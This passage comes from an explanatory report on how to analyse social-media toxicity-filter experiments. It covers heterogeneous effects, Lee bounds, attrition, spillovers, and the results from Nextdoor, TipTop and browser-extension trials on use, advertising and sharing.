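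Staggered start dates are simpler to handle with one row per user. The analyst averages each person's outcome over fixed periods before and after their start date, then adds an indicator for each start date to the regression. Nextdoor's first trial enrolled members in five waves between August and October 2022. Grüning and Katsaros compared the 30 days before each member's enrolment with the 30 days after. Their sample had equal numbers of treated and control members in every wave, so seasonal changes affected both groups alike.

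### Users who saw the most toxic posts

A filter can't do much for someone who never sees toxic posts, so the effect may be larger than average among users who see many of them. Analysts can check this by grouping users by their baseline exposure. They can't use exposure during the trial, because the treatment changes it. The few treated users who see many toxic posts despite the filter are unusual, and the control group has no matching set of users to compare them with.

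Kalra ranked users by the toxic share of their baseline feed and divided them into five equal groups. In the top fifth, treated users viewed 49% fewer toxic posts than control users, but in the bottom fifth they viewed roughly 30% more. The average fall of 27% describes neither group well because it combines effects in opposite directions.

To test whether an effect really differs between two groups of users, the regression needs an interaction term:

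outcome = α + τ × treated + γ × heavy viewer + φ × treated × heavy viewer + error.

Here τ is the effect on light viewers, τ + φ is the effect on heavy viewers, and φ is the difference between these effects. Testing each group separately does not show whether the effects differ. For example, an effect of −2 with a standard error of 0.9 is significant and an effect of −1 with the same standard error is not, but the difference of 1 has a standard error of 1.27 and is not significant.

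Such differences are hard to measure. If the analyst splits a sample in half, as Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues did at the median baseline toxicity, the standard error of φ is about twice that of the overall effect, so detecting a difference half as large as the overall effect would take 16 times as many users as detecting the overall effect.

The problem is worse when heavy viewers are rare. In an analysis of 40,000 members from Nextdoor's second trial, only 2,828 had seen any offensive post or comment in the 30 days before enrolment. The filter changed these members' feeds the most, but Grüning and Katsaros found no change in their use, viewing or posting. But even if their sessions varied no more than other people's, the standard error would be about 0.68 sessions, six times the error for the full sample, and heavy users' sessions probably vary more.

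Exposure also tends to drift back towards the average after an unusually high or low baseline. Some people count as heavy viewers only because of one bad argument in the neighbourhood that month, and they will see fewer toxic posts later even without a filter. A before-and-after comparison of treated heavy viewers would wrongly include this fall in the filter's effect. Comparing them with control users from the same baseline group avoids this error, because the control users' exposure drifts back too.

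Random assignment makes the estimated effect within each group trustworthy, but a difference in effect between the groups does not prove that past exposure caused it, because people were not randomly assigned to be heavy or light viewers. Kalra's heaviest viewers also looked at more political content, which they could easily find on other platforms, while the lightest viewers came to TipTop largely for greetings, which were harder to find elsewhere.

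## Checking for dropout, lost records and spillovers

Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start of a trial, but a treatment that drives some people away can make them different by the end. Suppose each group has 1,000 users, of whom 100 enjoy insults and share 10 toxic posts a month, while the other 900 share one. A filter changes nobody's sharing, but half of the treated users who enjoy insults get bored and leave. The control group averages 1.9 toxic shares. The 950 treated users who remain average 1.47, or 22% fewer, although none of them shares less than before. Dropout that differs between the groups is called differential attrition.

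How much dropout biases the results depends on the outcome. In platform records, someone who leaves views and shares nothing on the platform, so zero is the correct value and nobody has to be excluded. Kalra uses zeros for TipTop, where 3.0% of control users and 3.6% of treated users left. The toxic share of views, however, is undefined for someone who views no posts. Kalra enters zero there too, which makes users who left look as if they had seen a cleaner feed, but this explains less than 0.05 of the 0.64 percentage point fall in the toxic share.

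Surveys have no such natural value. If a person doesn't answer the last questionnaire, nobody knows how that person felt about the other party.

### Lee bounds

Lee bounds, which the economist David Lee proposed in 2009, show how much dropout could have changed a result. Suppose a trial has 1,000 people in each group, and 84% of the control group and 80% of the treated group answer the last survey. The 840 control users rate their warmth towards the other party at 30 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the 800 treated users rate it at 31.

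If the changed feed caused the extra dropout, 40 of the 840 control users would have left had they been in the treated group. They make up

(0.84 − 0.80) / 0.84 = 4.8%

of the control users who answered. The analyst can't tell who they are, so the method removes 40 people from each end of the range in turn. Here the 40 coldest control users average 0 and the 40 warmest average 80.

| Control users removed | Control average | Estimated effect |
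|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | +1 |
| The 40 coldest | 31.5 | −0.5 |
| The 40 warmest | 27.5 | +3.5 |

The effect lies between −0.5 and +3.5, so a four-point gap in dropout is enough to make it unclear whether the effect is positive or negative. Sampling error adds further uncertainty.

*Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) explains that the bounds describe only people who would have answered in either group. The bounds also require monotonicity, meaning that the treatment affects everyone's decision to stay in the same direction. Here, this means the changed feed may make people leave, but it can't make anyone stay who would otherwise have left. *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* (2023) notes that the opposite direction works equally well if it holds for everyone.

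A toxicity filter could easily break this rule by boring people who enjoy quarrels into leaving and keeping people whom abuse would have driven out. If it drove away 6% of users and kept another 6% who would otherwise have left, both groups would have the same response rate. The method would then remove nobody and give a single estimate, although 60 respondents in each group would have no counterpart among the other group's respondents. Equal dropout rates therefore don't prove that dropout left the comparison unbiased.

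Analysts can calculate the bounds separately for users who saw many toxic posts at baseline and users who saw few, so that the direction can differ between the two groups. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) warns that a single direction may be too strong an assumption even among people with the same measured traits. Without that assumption, an analyst would have to allow every missing answer to be anything from 0 to 100, and the effect in the example could lie anywhere between −16.4 and +19.6.

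The bounds widen as the gap in dropout grows, but they can still exclude zero if the effect is large. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on how people work with AI, had to remove 23.7% of the control group's results on one task and 29.3% on another. An estimate of −4.96 on the first task became a range from −7.01 to −3.34, which is entirely negative. An estimate of +0.77 on the second became a range from −1.58 to +1.90, which includes zero.

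Published bounds are worth checking with simple arithmetic. For the fifth of TipTop users with the most toxic baseline feeds, Kalra estimates that the random feed cut toxic views by 18.6 a month, gives Lee bounds of −247.8 and −19.7, and calls the bounds tight. But control users in this group viewed 37.6 toxic posts on average, so their average can't fall by 248. Departure rates differed by 0.6 percentage points, which means removing about 0.6% of control users to calculate the bounds. A bound as low as −247.8 would require removing more than 80% of them, so it looks like an error. The small difference in departure rates is better evidence that dropout caused little bias.

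### From 17,095 installations to 3,739 answers

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge lost most of its participants, some before it changed any feeds and some afterwards.

| Stage | People | Share of those who installed |
|---|---|---|
| Installed the extension | 17,095 | 100% |
| Completed the baseline survey | 16,823 | 98% |
| Also kept the extension for a week | 9,386 | 55% |
| Answered the survey before the November election | 5,700 | 33% |
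| Still had the extension on 10 January | 5,294 | 31% |
| Answered the last survey, in January | 3,739 | 22% |

The people counted at each stage are not always a subset of those counted at the stage before. Of the 9,386 people in the final sample, 53% answered either follow-up survey, so several hundred of the 5,700 answers must have come from people outside that sample.

The largest loss of participants came in the first week. Stray and colleagues suspect that confusion about payment contributed, since people earned $5 for each of two surveys that were months away. Reordering began only after 14 days, so a person's group could not have influenced a decision to leave that early. The one-week rule therefore limits the results to people patient enough to keep the extension, but it does not bias the comparison between groups.

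The same reasoning applies to any cut-off up to 14 days. Stray and colleagues repeated the analysis with cut-offs of two days and two weeks, and the estimated effect on polarization barely changed. The estimated fall in total time on the three platforms varied more, at 0.21 minutes a day with the two-day cut-off and 0.11 with the two-week cut-off, though sampling error could explain the difference. A six-week cut-off would have been a mistake, because by then the new feed might have caused some people to leave.

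Dropout before the last survey is more worrying for that reason. Someone whose feed had filled with posts about compassion could have removed the extension in October, while a similar person in the control group stayed. Stray and colleagues looked for such a pattern and found none. At least one follow-up survey was answered by 53.4% of the control group, and the share was 0.3 percentage points higher in the treated group, with a standard error of 1.2 points. They also predicted each person's chance of answering from traits such as education, party and baseline polarization. The predictions were about equally accurate in both groups, which suggests that the same kinds of people dropped out of each.

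These tests leave some room for bias. They count people who answered either survey, so they could miss a difference in response rates to the last one. They are also less precise for individual programs. Among users whose program demoted toxic posts, the response rate was 1.6 percentage points lower than in the control group, with a 95% interval from 4.9 points lower to 1.7 points higher. If the 1.6 points were a real effect of the program, Lee bounds would remove 3% of the control users who answered. For a normally distributed outcome, removing 3% from one end moves the average by 0.07 standard deviations, which is more than the program's estimated reduction in polarization of 0.042 standard deviations. Analysing each person's change since baseline would narrow the bounds, because changes vary less than levels.

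The daily records of time spent are weaker in a different way, because once someone removes the extension, researchers no longer know how long that person spends on Facebook. Entering zero would therefore be wrong here, although it is right on TipTop. The regressions for time spent use 1,636,498 rows, or about 170 days per person, which is close to the full length of the study, even though more than two fifths of the sample had removed the extension by 10 January. The analysis therefore probably counts the days after removal as zero minutes. If people removed the extension equally often in every group, this only makes the effects look smaller, but if reordering caused removals, each removal would look like a person giving up social media.

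### Lost and deleted records

Records can also go missing for people who stay in the experiment. A fault spoiled the Challenge's Facebook view records from before September 2024. It affected all groups, so it did not favour any of them, but those months were the baseline for the registered analysis, which compared each person's behaviour before and after the change.

Because of the fault, Stray and colleagues could not use two outcomes they had registered, the number of posts seen and the engagement rate (likes, shares and other reactions per post seen). They reported the total number of reactions instead. The engagement rate can change even when this total does not. If a user reacts to 5 posts out of 100 and later to 5 out of 80, the total is the same but the rate rises from 5% to 6.25%.

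A treatment can also change the baseline retroactively. Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, describe a trial on X in Nigeria that showed users video messages against ethnic hate. In posts from the two months before the campaign, treated users already seemed slightly less hateful than control users. They attribute this to some treated users deleting recent posts after seeing the messages. Using those months as the baseline would have subtracted part of the effect from the estimate, so the team used posts from January to July 2023, at least four months before the campaign.

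### Phones and other apps

An extension on a computer neither changes nor records what people see on their phones. If someone does only 30% of their social media use on a computer, the Challenge's minimum, even a perfect filter would leave 70% of their feed unchanged.

Dividing the effect by the share of use on a computer corrects for the unaltered phone feed only if people don't change their phone use in response to the extension. Suppose Dana normally sees 20 toxic posts a day on her laptop and 20 on her phone. The extension hides all 20 on the laptop, so it records a fall of 100%, but her total exposure falls by 50%. If she finds the laptop feed dull and scrolls longer on her phone, where she now sees 30, her total exposure falls by only 25%.

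People can also move to another app. In Kalra's surveys, treated users who had seen the most toxic posts at baseline reported spending more time on other platforms than similar control users did. These users did see fewer toxic posts on TipTop, but its records don't cover what they saw elsewhere. The survey evidence for this move is also subject to dropout, because most people who received the survey did not answer it.

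### How one person's treatment reaches others

Everything so far assumes that users' behaviour depends only on their own feeds. But a treated user who sees fewer insults may pass fewer on, including to users in the control group. An effect of one user's treatment on another user's behaviour is called a spillover.

A simple model shows what this does to a trial:

outcome = α + τ × treated + σ × share of contacts treated.

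Suppose people share 20 toxic posts a month when nobody is treated. Being treated lowers that number by 2 (τ = −2), and having all of one's contacts treated lowers it by another 3 (σ = −3). When a computer randomly assigns individuals to treatment or control, both groups have the same share of treated contacts on average.

| Share of all users treated | Control average | Treated average | Difference |
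|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | | |
| 1% | 19.97 | 17.97 | −2 |
| 50% | 18.5 | 16.5 | −2 |
| Everyone | | 15 | |

Changing everyone's feed would lower toxic sharing by 5, but both trials measure a reduction of 2. A larger trial would still underestimate the effect, because the spillover lowers both groups' averages equally and cancels out of the difference.

Spillovers may also reach only the control group. If a filter already hides every insult from treated users, they are unaffected when their friends share fewer. With the same numbers, the treated average would be 18 in any trial, while the control average would fall to 18.5 when half of all users were treated. The measured effect would then be 0.5 instead of 2. In this case, a trial on 1% of users would give an effect of 1.97, which is very close to the right answer.

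### Why a 1% trial can't show what happens at full scale

People who post also respond to their audiences. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that they learn "what travels" from ranking, which gradually changes the messages available to everyone. Experiments that measure only how a ranked feed affects the person viewing it miss this change.

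If a program halves the views of toxic posts for 1% of users, an author whose insults usually reach 10,000 people loses about 50 views per insult and won't notice. If the program covers everyone, the author loses 5,000 views per insult and has a reason to write something else.

Kalra notes that TipTop's users rarely interact with each other, and argues that authors' incentives did not change because only 1% of users got a random feed. This argument is a good defence of the comparison between the groups, but it also means that the trial cannot show how authors would react if TipTop changed every feed.

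A small trial could underestimate or overestimate the effect of reranking at full scale. Stray and colleagues expect larger reductions in polarization at that scale, because less polarized users would share less divisive content and people who write posts would adapt to the new ranking. They acknowledge that their design can't estimate these effects. People might instead learn to phrase contempt in posts so that the classifier misses it, and then a small trial would overestimate the benefit.

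The effect on platform use is just as uncertain. If some people leave because their feeds have become dull, their friends have less reason to stay, so a small trial would understate the loss of users from reordering everyone's feed. But some treated users may leave because they can't follow the quarrels their friends are talking about. They wouldn't have that reason to leave if nobody saw the quarrels, so the trial would overstate the loss.

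### Measuring spillovers in Nigeria

To measure spillovers, researchers need people who differ by chance in how many of their contacts are treated. The Nigerian trial was designed to create such differences, though it used advertisements on X and did not rerank feeds. For 20 weeks from November 2023, the advertisements showed a 42-second video in which Nigerian celebrities asked people to stop posting hate towards other ethnic groups. All 73,136 users in the analysis had posted, reposted or liked hateful content at least twice.

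Jahani and colleagues mapped who mentioned or reposted whom, divided the users into 4,253 clusters of people who interacted often, and randomly assigned each cluster to treatment or control. With cluster assignment alone, most treated users would have had mainly treated contacts, making it hard to separate the effect of seeing the video from the effect of having friends who saw it. So they also switched each user's assignment with a probability of 18%. This made about 82% of people in treated clusters eligible for the video, compared with about 18% in control clusters, and meant that any cluster could include people whose assignment differed from that of most of their contacts.

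The team classed users as highly exposed if at least 70% of their ties to other participants, weighted by how often they interacted, were with treated users, and as having low exposure if at least 70% were with control users. People with one contact always fall into one of these classes, while people with contacts in many clusters rarely do, so a plain comparison would overrepresent people with few contacts. To correct for this, the researchers simulated the assignment 50,000 times, recorded how often each user fell into each class, and gave more weight to users who had been unlikely to end up in their actual class.

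Dropout was not a serious problem. Of the 80,154 people assigned, 2,369 went inactive before the campaign and 4,649 later deleted their accounts, made them private or were suspended. The video could have caused only the later losses, which differed between the groups by less than 0.1 percentage points. The data rule out a gap of more than about 0.6 points.

Hateful posts fell by 2.5% among users assigned to the video, although X showed it to only 45.8% of them. Total posting by all assigned users fell by 4.6%, so it is unclear whether their remaining posts became more civil. Control users whose contacts were mostly treated did not behave significantly differently from those whose contacts were mostly untreated (p = 0.77).

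This is weak evidence against spillovers, because participants had little contact with one another. Only 3.39% of the accounts they reposted belonged to other participants. About 78% of the accounts a person reposted in one month were not ones they reposted the next month, so a map of contacts drawn before the campaign was soon out of date.

Jahani and colleagues therefore also studied 400 authors outside the trial who had received at least 37% of their reposts from participants. By chance, some of these authors had a larger share of treated users in their audience than others. For each additional percentage point, reposts of the author's hateful posts fell by 2.9% among participants (p = 0.019) and by 2.1% among people outside the trial (p = 0.075). The team calculated these p-values by repeating the random assignment 10,000 times on a computer and checking how often chance alone produced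 a relationship as strong.

From these figures, the team calculates that the campaign cut reposts of these authors' hateful posts by roughly 53%. That is hard to reconcile with the direct effect. About a fifth of a typical author's audience was treated, and treated users made only 2.6% fewer hateful reposts, which by itself would reduce reposts of an author's hateful posts by about 0.5%, a hundredth of the estimate. Jahani and colleagues suggest that X's ranking program showed the posts to fewer people once they got fewer reposts, and treated users did shift towards reposting larger accounts. But the 53% also depends on extending a straight line to authors with no treated audience, and few of the 400 were close to that, so the direction of the spillover is more believable than its size.

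A platform could use the same design to test a toxicity filter. It could filter the feeds of 10% of users in some clusters and 90% in others, and compare control users across the two kinds of cluster. It could also follow authors whose audiences happened to be mostly treated, to see whether they began to write differently.

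## Effects on time spent, posts viewed and advertising

People used Facebook less when a browser extension hid toxic posts, but Nextdoor members used the site about as much as before when the company's filter hid such posts. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the extension removed far more of the feed than Nextdoor's filter did, and some of the estimates are very uncertain.

### Less use of Facebook, little change on Twitter

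The main evidence that hiding toxic content reduces social media use is a browser-extension trial by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, forthcoming in the *American Economic Review*. They recruited 742 people in July 2022, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, and randomly assigned 391 of them to the treated group. The extension scored English text with Detoxify and hid toxic posts, comments and replies on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. During the two baseline weeks, participants spent an average of 57 minutes a day on the three platforms on their computers, more than half of it on Twitter.

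The table gives the estimated effects per user per day from the January 2025 working paper, with standard errors in brackets and each effect as a percentage of the study average. The abstract of the May 2026 revision by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues reports the same overall pattern.

| Outcome per day | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | −1.31 (0.40), −9% | −0.35 (1.00), −1% | −0.61 (0.27), −7% |
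| Sessions | −0.47 (0.32), −12% | −1.38 (0.46), −24% | −0.89 (0.38), −22% |
| Posts and comments offered | −16.5 (2.6), −23% | +0.2 (8.1), 0% | −1.9 (1.7), −5% |
| Advertisements offered | −2.30 (0.43), −27% | −0.56 (0.32), −6% | Not measured |
| Comment sections opened | −0.58 (0.12), −24% | −0.63 (0.15), −13% | Not measured |
| Likes, other reactions and posts | −0.55 (0.30), −10% | +0.50 (0.57), +4% | +0.16 (0.08), +36% |
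| Toxicity score of what users wrote | −0.011 (0.006), −30% | −0.019 (0.006), −25% | −0.037 (0.035), −46% |

The number of posts and comments "offered" includes those the extension hid. If a user scrolls past 100 posts and the extension hides 7, the number offered is still 100. Hiding posts doesn't lower this number by itself, so a fall means that people scrolled less. On Facebook it fell by 23%, while time spent fell by only 9%, so treated users also scrolled more slowly, passing roughly 15% fewer items per minute.

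On Twitter, treated users had a quarter fewer sessions, although they spent about as long there and scrolled about as far. This may be because a session ended when the user switched to another platform or when no new post had loaded for three minutes. Treated users may have switched between platforms less often and stayed longer each time, which would matter little to a company that earns money from the posts and advertisements people scroll past.

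The filter seems to have affected what people read more than what they publicly reacted to. On both Facebook and Twitter, treated users opened fewer comment sections, but the number of likes, other reactions and posts did not clearly change. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues point out that other people can see a like and may read it as an endorsement, but they can't see who opens a comment section. On Twitter, the number of comments offered fell by 13%, but the number of posts in the main feed did not fall.

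The fall of 1.3 minutes on Facebook is small in absolute terms. The team cites an earlier experiment in which paying people $2.50 for each hour they gave up cut their social media use by 56 minutes a day. But the fall is large for the amount of content removed. *Social media advertising loads as prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 1,810 Facebook users that hid 82% of advertisements from one group, whose time on the platform rose by only 6%. Facebook shows about one advertisement for every eight posts and comments, according to *Essays on Economics of Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2025), so hiding those advertisements removed about 9% of the page's content. The toxicity filter removed 4.9% of posts and comments on Facebook and changed time spent by more.

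### What fewer advertisements cost

Facebook's advertisements look much like ordinary posts, so the extension could not recognise them as they appeared. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues later trained a language model to identify them from the text of each post. They used 199 labelled posts, 70% for training and 30% for testing. In the test, every post the model flagged was an advertisement, and it found 89.5% of the advertisements present. The extension hid very few advertisements, since only 0.8% were toxic. The 27% drop in advertisements on Facebook therefore came from people scrolling less, and is close to the 25% drop in posts offered in the main feed.

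Clicks on advertisements fell by about a fifth on both Facebook and Twitter, but the share of advertisements that people clicked on did not change. The extension could not observe clicks directly, so it inferred one when a user left for an unrelated website within two minutes of an advertisement appearing.

In 2022, advertisers paid about $6.72 per thousand views on Facebook in the United States and $1.74 on Twitter. The Facebook loss per user was therefore

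2.297 × $6.72 / 1,000 ≈ 1.5 cents a day.

The team estimates the total for all participants over the six weeks at $440. Facebook would have to charge about 37% more per view to make up for 27% fewer views (1 / 0.73 = 1.37). Advertisers might pay extra to keep their brands away from insults, but the team doubts they would pay enough. Twitter's average ad price fell from $1.75 to $0.68 after Elon Musk bought the company and many advertisers complained about the content near their ads. By 2024 the price had risen to $2.23.

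### Where the time went

Treated users spent 1.8 more minutes a day (standard error 0.8), an increase of 22%, on 38 other social networking and messaging sites, where the extension hid nothing. Nearly all of this extra time went to social media such as Reddit. Time on the three filtered platforms fell by an estimated total of about 2.3 minutes a day, so other sites may have gained most of what these platforms lost. If so, a company that filtered toxic posts when its competitors did not would lose business to them, and its users would still see some toxic posts elsewhere.

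People could also have switched to their phones. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues checked this with Twitter's own data, which record the device used for each post. Treated users wrote 31% fewer posts from their phones and reposted 61% less. These falls are suspiciously large, because they exceed the effects on desktop use even though the filter ran only on the desktop. The phone data also cover only some days. The results are therefore better evidence against a large shift to phones than for a real 61% fall in reposting.

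### How certain the browser results are

The table uses Driscoll-Kraay standard errors, which may be too small if people's habits change for weeks at a time. For an index that combines time, posts, advertisements and other measures of use, the team also reports results with errors clustered by user. This index fell by 0.054 standard deviations, with a Driscoll-Kraay error of 0.010. With clustered errors, the fall is significant only at the 10% level, which implies an error of about 0.03, three times the Driscoll-Kraay error. For the Facebook index, the clustered error must be between 2.2 and 2.9 times the Driscoll-Kraay error.

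If the standard error for minutes on Facebook grows by a similar factor, it rises from 0.40 to about 1.0, and the 95% interval for time on Facebook runs from a 23% fall to a 5% rise.

The evidence that people scrolled less on Facebook is stronger than the evidence that they spent less time there. Average daily time on Facebook had a standard deviation of 32.4 minutes across users at baseline. If it varied as much during the treatment, a fall of 1.3 minutes among the 577 Facebook users would be significant only if the correlation between users' times in the two periods was at least 0.97. For sessions on Nextdoor, the correlation was 0.91. If the standard errors were 2.9 times as large, the fall in posts offered on Facebook would still be significant and the fall in advertisements would be borderline.

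The estimated effect also depends on which outcomes are included. A narrower index that the team planned before the trial, covering time, content viewed, and reactions and posts, fell by 0.032 standard deviations (error 0.013). The larger fall of 0.054 is for an index that adds advertisements, clicks and sessions, some of which the team had not expected to be able to measure.

The regressions for both indices include only the 664 participants who were still active on the last day (91% of the treated group and 87.5% of the control group). Chance could explain this difference in dropout. When the team added people who had left in the last two weeks, the fall in the broader index was still statistically significant with Driscoll-Kraay standard errors.

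Most of the effect came from users whose feeds were more toxic at baseline. The broader index fell by 0.094 standard deviations among users above the median for baseline toxicity, compared with a non-significant 0.018 among those below it. The extension had more to remove from the more toxic feeds, and these users may also have liked toxic posts more, which would explain why the platforms showed them so many. The trial can't separate the two reasons.

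The experiment also had no control group with posts hidden at random, so part of the effect could come from removing posts the platform had chosen to hold people's attention. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues reply that disturbing a feed does not always reduce use, and cite a Facebook experiment in which showing people less from like-minded sources did not change their time on the platform. The later mental health trial did have a random-hiding group, but Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues did not use it to study engagement because the extension began hiding posts immediately, which left no baseline for behaviour, and the sample was too small to study engagement without one.

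### Two large trials on Nextdoor

Nextdoor could measure behaviour in far larger groups of 50,000 members each. Grüning and Katsaros analysed two of its trials. In the first, the filter hid a reported comment only if Nextdoor's own model also predicted that community moderators would vote to remove it. Members could switch the filter off for any post, but did so less than 1% of the times they saw the option. The second trial used Perspective's scores instead and covered the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia.

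Grüning and Katsaros found no significant effect on sessions, on the number of posts, comments or advertisements viewed, or on how much members wrote. Only the average toxicity of the comments members viewed changed significantly. In the second trial it fell by 4.8% in the treated group and 2.6% in the control group. Results were similar among 40,000 members of that trial followed for 200 days, so the filter doesn't seem to have had an effect that took months to appear.

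The table gives an approximate 95% interval for each outcome, as a percentage of the control group's average after enrolment. The intervals are calculated from the published averages and F statistics, in the same way as for sessions earlier.

| Outcome | First trial, 30 days | Second trial, 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | −1.5% to +0.4% | −2.6% to +1.1% |
| Posts viewed | −3% to +5% | −5% to +5% |
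| Comments viewed | −4% to +14% | −4% to +1% |
| Advertisements viewed | −2.2% to +0.8% | −10.9% to +1.5% |
| Comments written | −5% to +9% | −10% to +6% |
| Reactions given | −3% to +7% | −12% to +5% |

Both trials rule out falls as large as those on Facebook, where people scrolled past 23% fewer posts and comments and 27% fewer advertisements. The evidence on sessions is particularly good, since the first trial rules out a loss of more than about 1.5%. The evidence on writing is weaker, especially for offensive comments. In the second trial, members wrote an average of about 0.002 offensive comments each in 60 days, or roughly 100 for every 50,000 members. The margin of error is about a third of that average, so the trial could easily have missed a 25% fall.

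### A possible fall in advertising on Nextdoor

Advertisement views in the second trial deserve a closer look, because they are the outcome most directly tied to revenue and their interval allows a serious loss. The control group's average fell from 41.195 before enrolment to 40.017 afterwards, and the treated group's fell from 40.838 to 37.786. The difference-in-differences is

(37.786 − 40.838) − (40.017 − 41.195) = −3.052 + 1.178 = −1.874.

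The F statistic for this effect is 2.201, so

standard error = 1.874 / √2.201 = 1.263

95% interval = −1.874 ± 1.96 × 1.263 = −4.35 to 0.60.

The best estimate is a fall of 4.7%, and the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 10.9% to a rise of 1.5%. Grüning and Katsaros conclude from the two trials that even pervasive filtering does not reduce engagement. The second trial does not support so firm a conclusion about advertising. If prices stayed the same, a 5% fall in ad views would reduce ad revenue by 5%.

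Difference-in-differences is also a poor method for this outcome, because the baseline is so noisy. A regression with the baseline as a covariate would subtract only about 48% of it. The published figures are enough to work out what each method gives:

| Method | Effect | Standard error | 95% interval | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later averages only | −2.23 | 1.21 | −4.60 to 0.14 | −11.5% to +0.4% |
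| Difference-in-differences | −1.87 | 1.26 | −4.35 to 0.60 | −10.9% to +1.5% |
| Baseline as covariate | −2.06 | 0.87 | −3.77 to −0.35 | −9.4% to −0.9% |

The fall is statistically significant with the most precise method (p ≈ 0.02). Applying the same method to this trial's published figures for posts and comments viewed shows no significant effect.

There are good reasons to doubt that the fall in advertisement views is real. Grüning and Katsaros tested thirteen outcomes besides exposure. If these were independent and there were no real effects, the chance that at least one would reach this p-value is about one in five. A few users with very high view counts could also produce much of the difference. A single user with 20,000 advertisement views would raise the average of a group of 50,000 by 0.4, a fifth of the estimated effect.

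The other results do not fit a large fall either. Members viewed about as many posts as before, and advertisement views normally rise and fall with post views. In the first trial, where the filter removed at least as many offensive items per member, the change was between −2.2% and +0.8%. Chance is therefore the most likely explanation, but Nextdoor would need to look further before assuming that the filter does not reduce advertisement views. Grüning and Katsaros have published their data, so other researchers can repeat the analysis with the heaviest users' values capped.

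The Bayes factors that Grüning and Katsaros report are inconclusive. For advertisement views in the second trial, the data were about 14 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. But that figure comes from a subsample of 1,000 members, where the standard error is 12.6 views, or 32% of the average, which is ten times as large as in the full sample. The subsample is too small to detect a 5% fall.

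The small subsample is also why the same check missed the 70% fall in views of offensive comments. The F statistic for that fall was 603 in the full sample, but it shrinks roughly in proportion to sample size. In a typical subsample of 1,000 it would be about 6, and it could be much lower by chance. Even for offensive posts, where views fell by 95%, the Bayes factor favoured an effect by only 1.5 to 1.

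### Why Facebook and Nextdoor give different answers

The amount of content removed could explain the whole difference. Nextdoor's second filter removed about 0.25 offensive posts and comments per member in 60 days, or 0.1% of the roughly 246 viewed. On Facebook, the browser extension hid 4.9% of posts and comments, and time spent fell by 9.2%, or about 1.9% for each 1% hidden. If Nextdoor members had responded at the same rate, their use would have fallen by about 0.2%. A drop of that size is well inside the interval for sessions, and detecting it reliably would take nearly nine million members per group. The two trials are therefore compatible, and Nextdoor's null result is weak evidence about what would happen if a filter removed several percent of a feed.

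Grüning and Katsaros argue instead that hiding posts silently does not change behaviour because nobody learns that the platform has acted. They rule out a weak treatment as the reason because exposure fell by 12% in one trial and 95% in the other without any change in behaviour. But both of their filters removed only a tiny part of what members saw, according to the exposure figures. The browser extension also hid posts silently, and its users did scroll less on Facebook. Telling authors why a platform has hidden their posts may well change what they write, but silence alone can't explain why readers responded to the extension and not to the filters.

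The extension hid more on Twitter (7.2%) than on Facebook (4.9%), yet the clear falls in scrolling and advertising were on Facebook, so the amount hidden doesn't fully explain the effects either. The estimate for time spent on Twitter is so imprecise that a 9% fall is possible there too. However, the number of posts in Twitter's main feed rose by 6% (standard error 5%), which makes a fall like Facebook's 25% unlikely unless that standard error is also much too small. People may use the two platforms for different reasons, or the participants, most of whom were recruited through Twitter advertisements, may have been more attached to Twitter.

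The different cut-offs, 0.3 for the extension and 0.70 for Nextdoor's second filter, probably matter less than they seem to. The average toxicity score in the browser trial was 0.064 before hiding and 0.017 afterwards, with 6.6% of the content hidden. For the averages to fit together, the hidden items must have scored about 0.7 on average:

(0.064 − 0.934 × 0.017) / 0.066 ≈ 0.73.

A cut-off of 0.70 would therefore still have hidden many of the same posts. Even allowing for differences between Detoxify and Perspective, it would not have reduced the share hidden from 6.6% to near 0.1%, so most of the gap must come from Nextdoor being much less hostile.

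The people in the two studies also differed. Nextdoor's members were ordinary users who did not know about the trial. They visited about once every five days, so they may have had less of a habit to change. The browser trial's participants had volunteered and used social media heavily on computers, and 53% were Democrats, compared with 35% of Twitter users in general. Even so, half of those on Facebook used it on their computers for less than four minutes a day, so an average fall of 1.3 minutes must come largely from a minority of heavy users.

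Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues call for trials that platforms run without their users' knowledge. If Facebook or X hid several percent of the feed for 50,000 people, on phones as well as computers, the trial would combine the strong treatment of the browser study with a sample as large as Nextdoor's. It could also hide random posts for another group, to test whether people scroll less because toxic posts are gone or because the feed matches their tastes less well.

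## Effects on sharing and writing toxic posts

When people see fewer toxic posts, they also share fewer, but the number they share falls by less than the number they see. The main evidence is Kalra's trial on TipTop, which replaced the personalised feeds of about 2 million users with random posts and left those of about 6 million control users unchanged. The trial did not demote posts by toxicity score because TipTop refused to do so for fear of seeming partisan. Kalra analysed 231,814 active Hindi-language users over the first month, from 10 February to 10 March 2023.

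To make the feed random, TipTop replaced the numbers that describe each treated user's tastes with random numbers close to the control group's average, and drew new ones every day. People who liked political insults and people who liked good-morning greetings then got much the same mix of posts. The posts treated users saw were also less popular, with 58% fewer views across the platform, on average, than the posts control users saw.

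Sharing on TipTop means sending a post to someone on WhatsApp, not publishing it on a profile. Most users never create posts, so the trial measures what people share rather than what they write.

### What changed in the first month

| Average per user | Control | Treated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts viewed | 246.7 | 211.2 | −14% |
| Toxic posts viewed | 18.8 | 13.8 | −27% |
| Posts shared | 18.4 | 12.0 | −35% |
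| Toxic posts shared | 0.47 | 0.38 | −20% |
| Toxic shares per toxic view | 0.040 | 0.047 | +18% |

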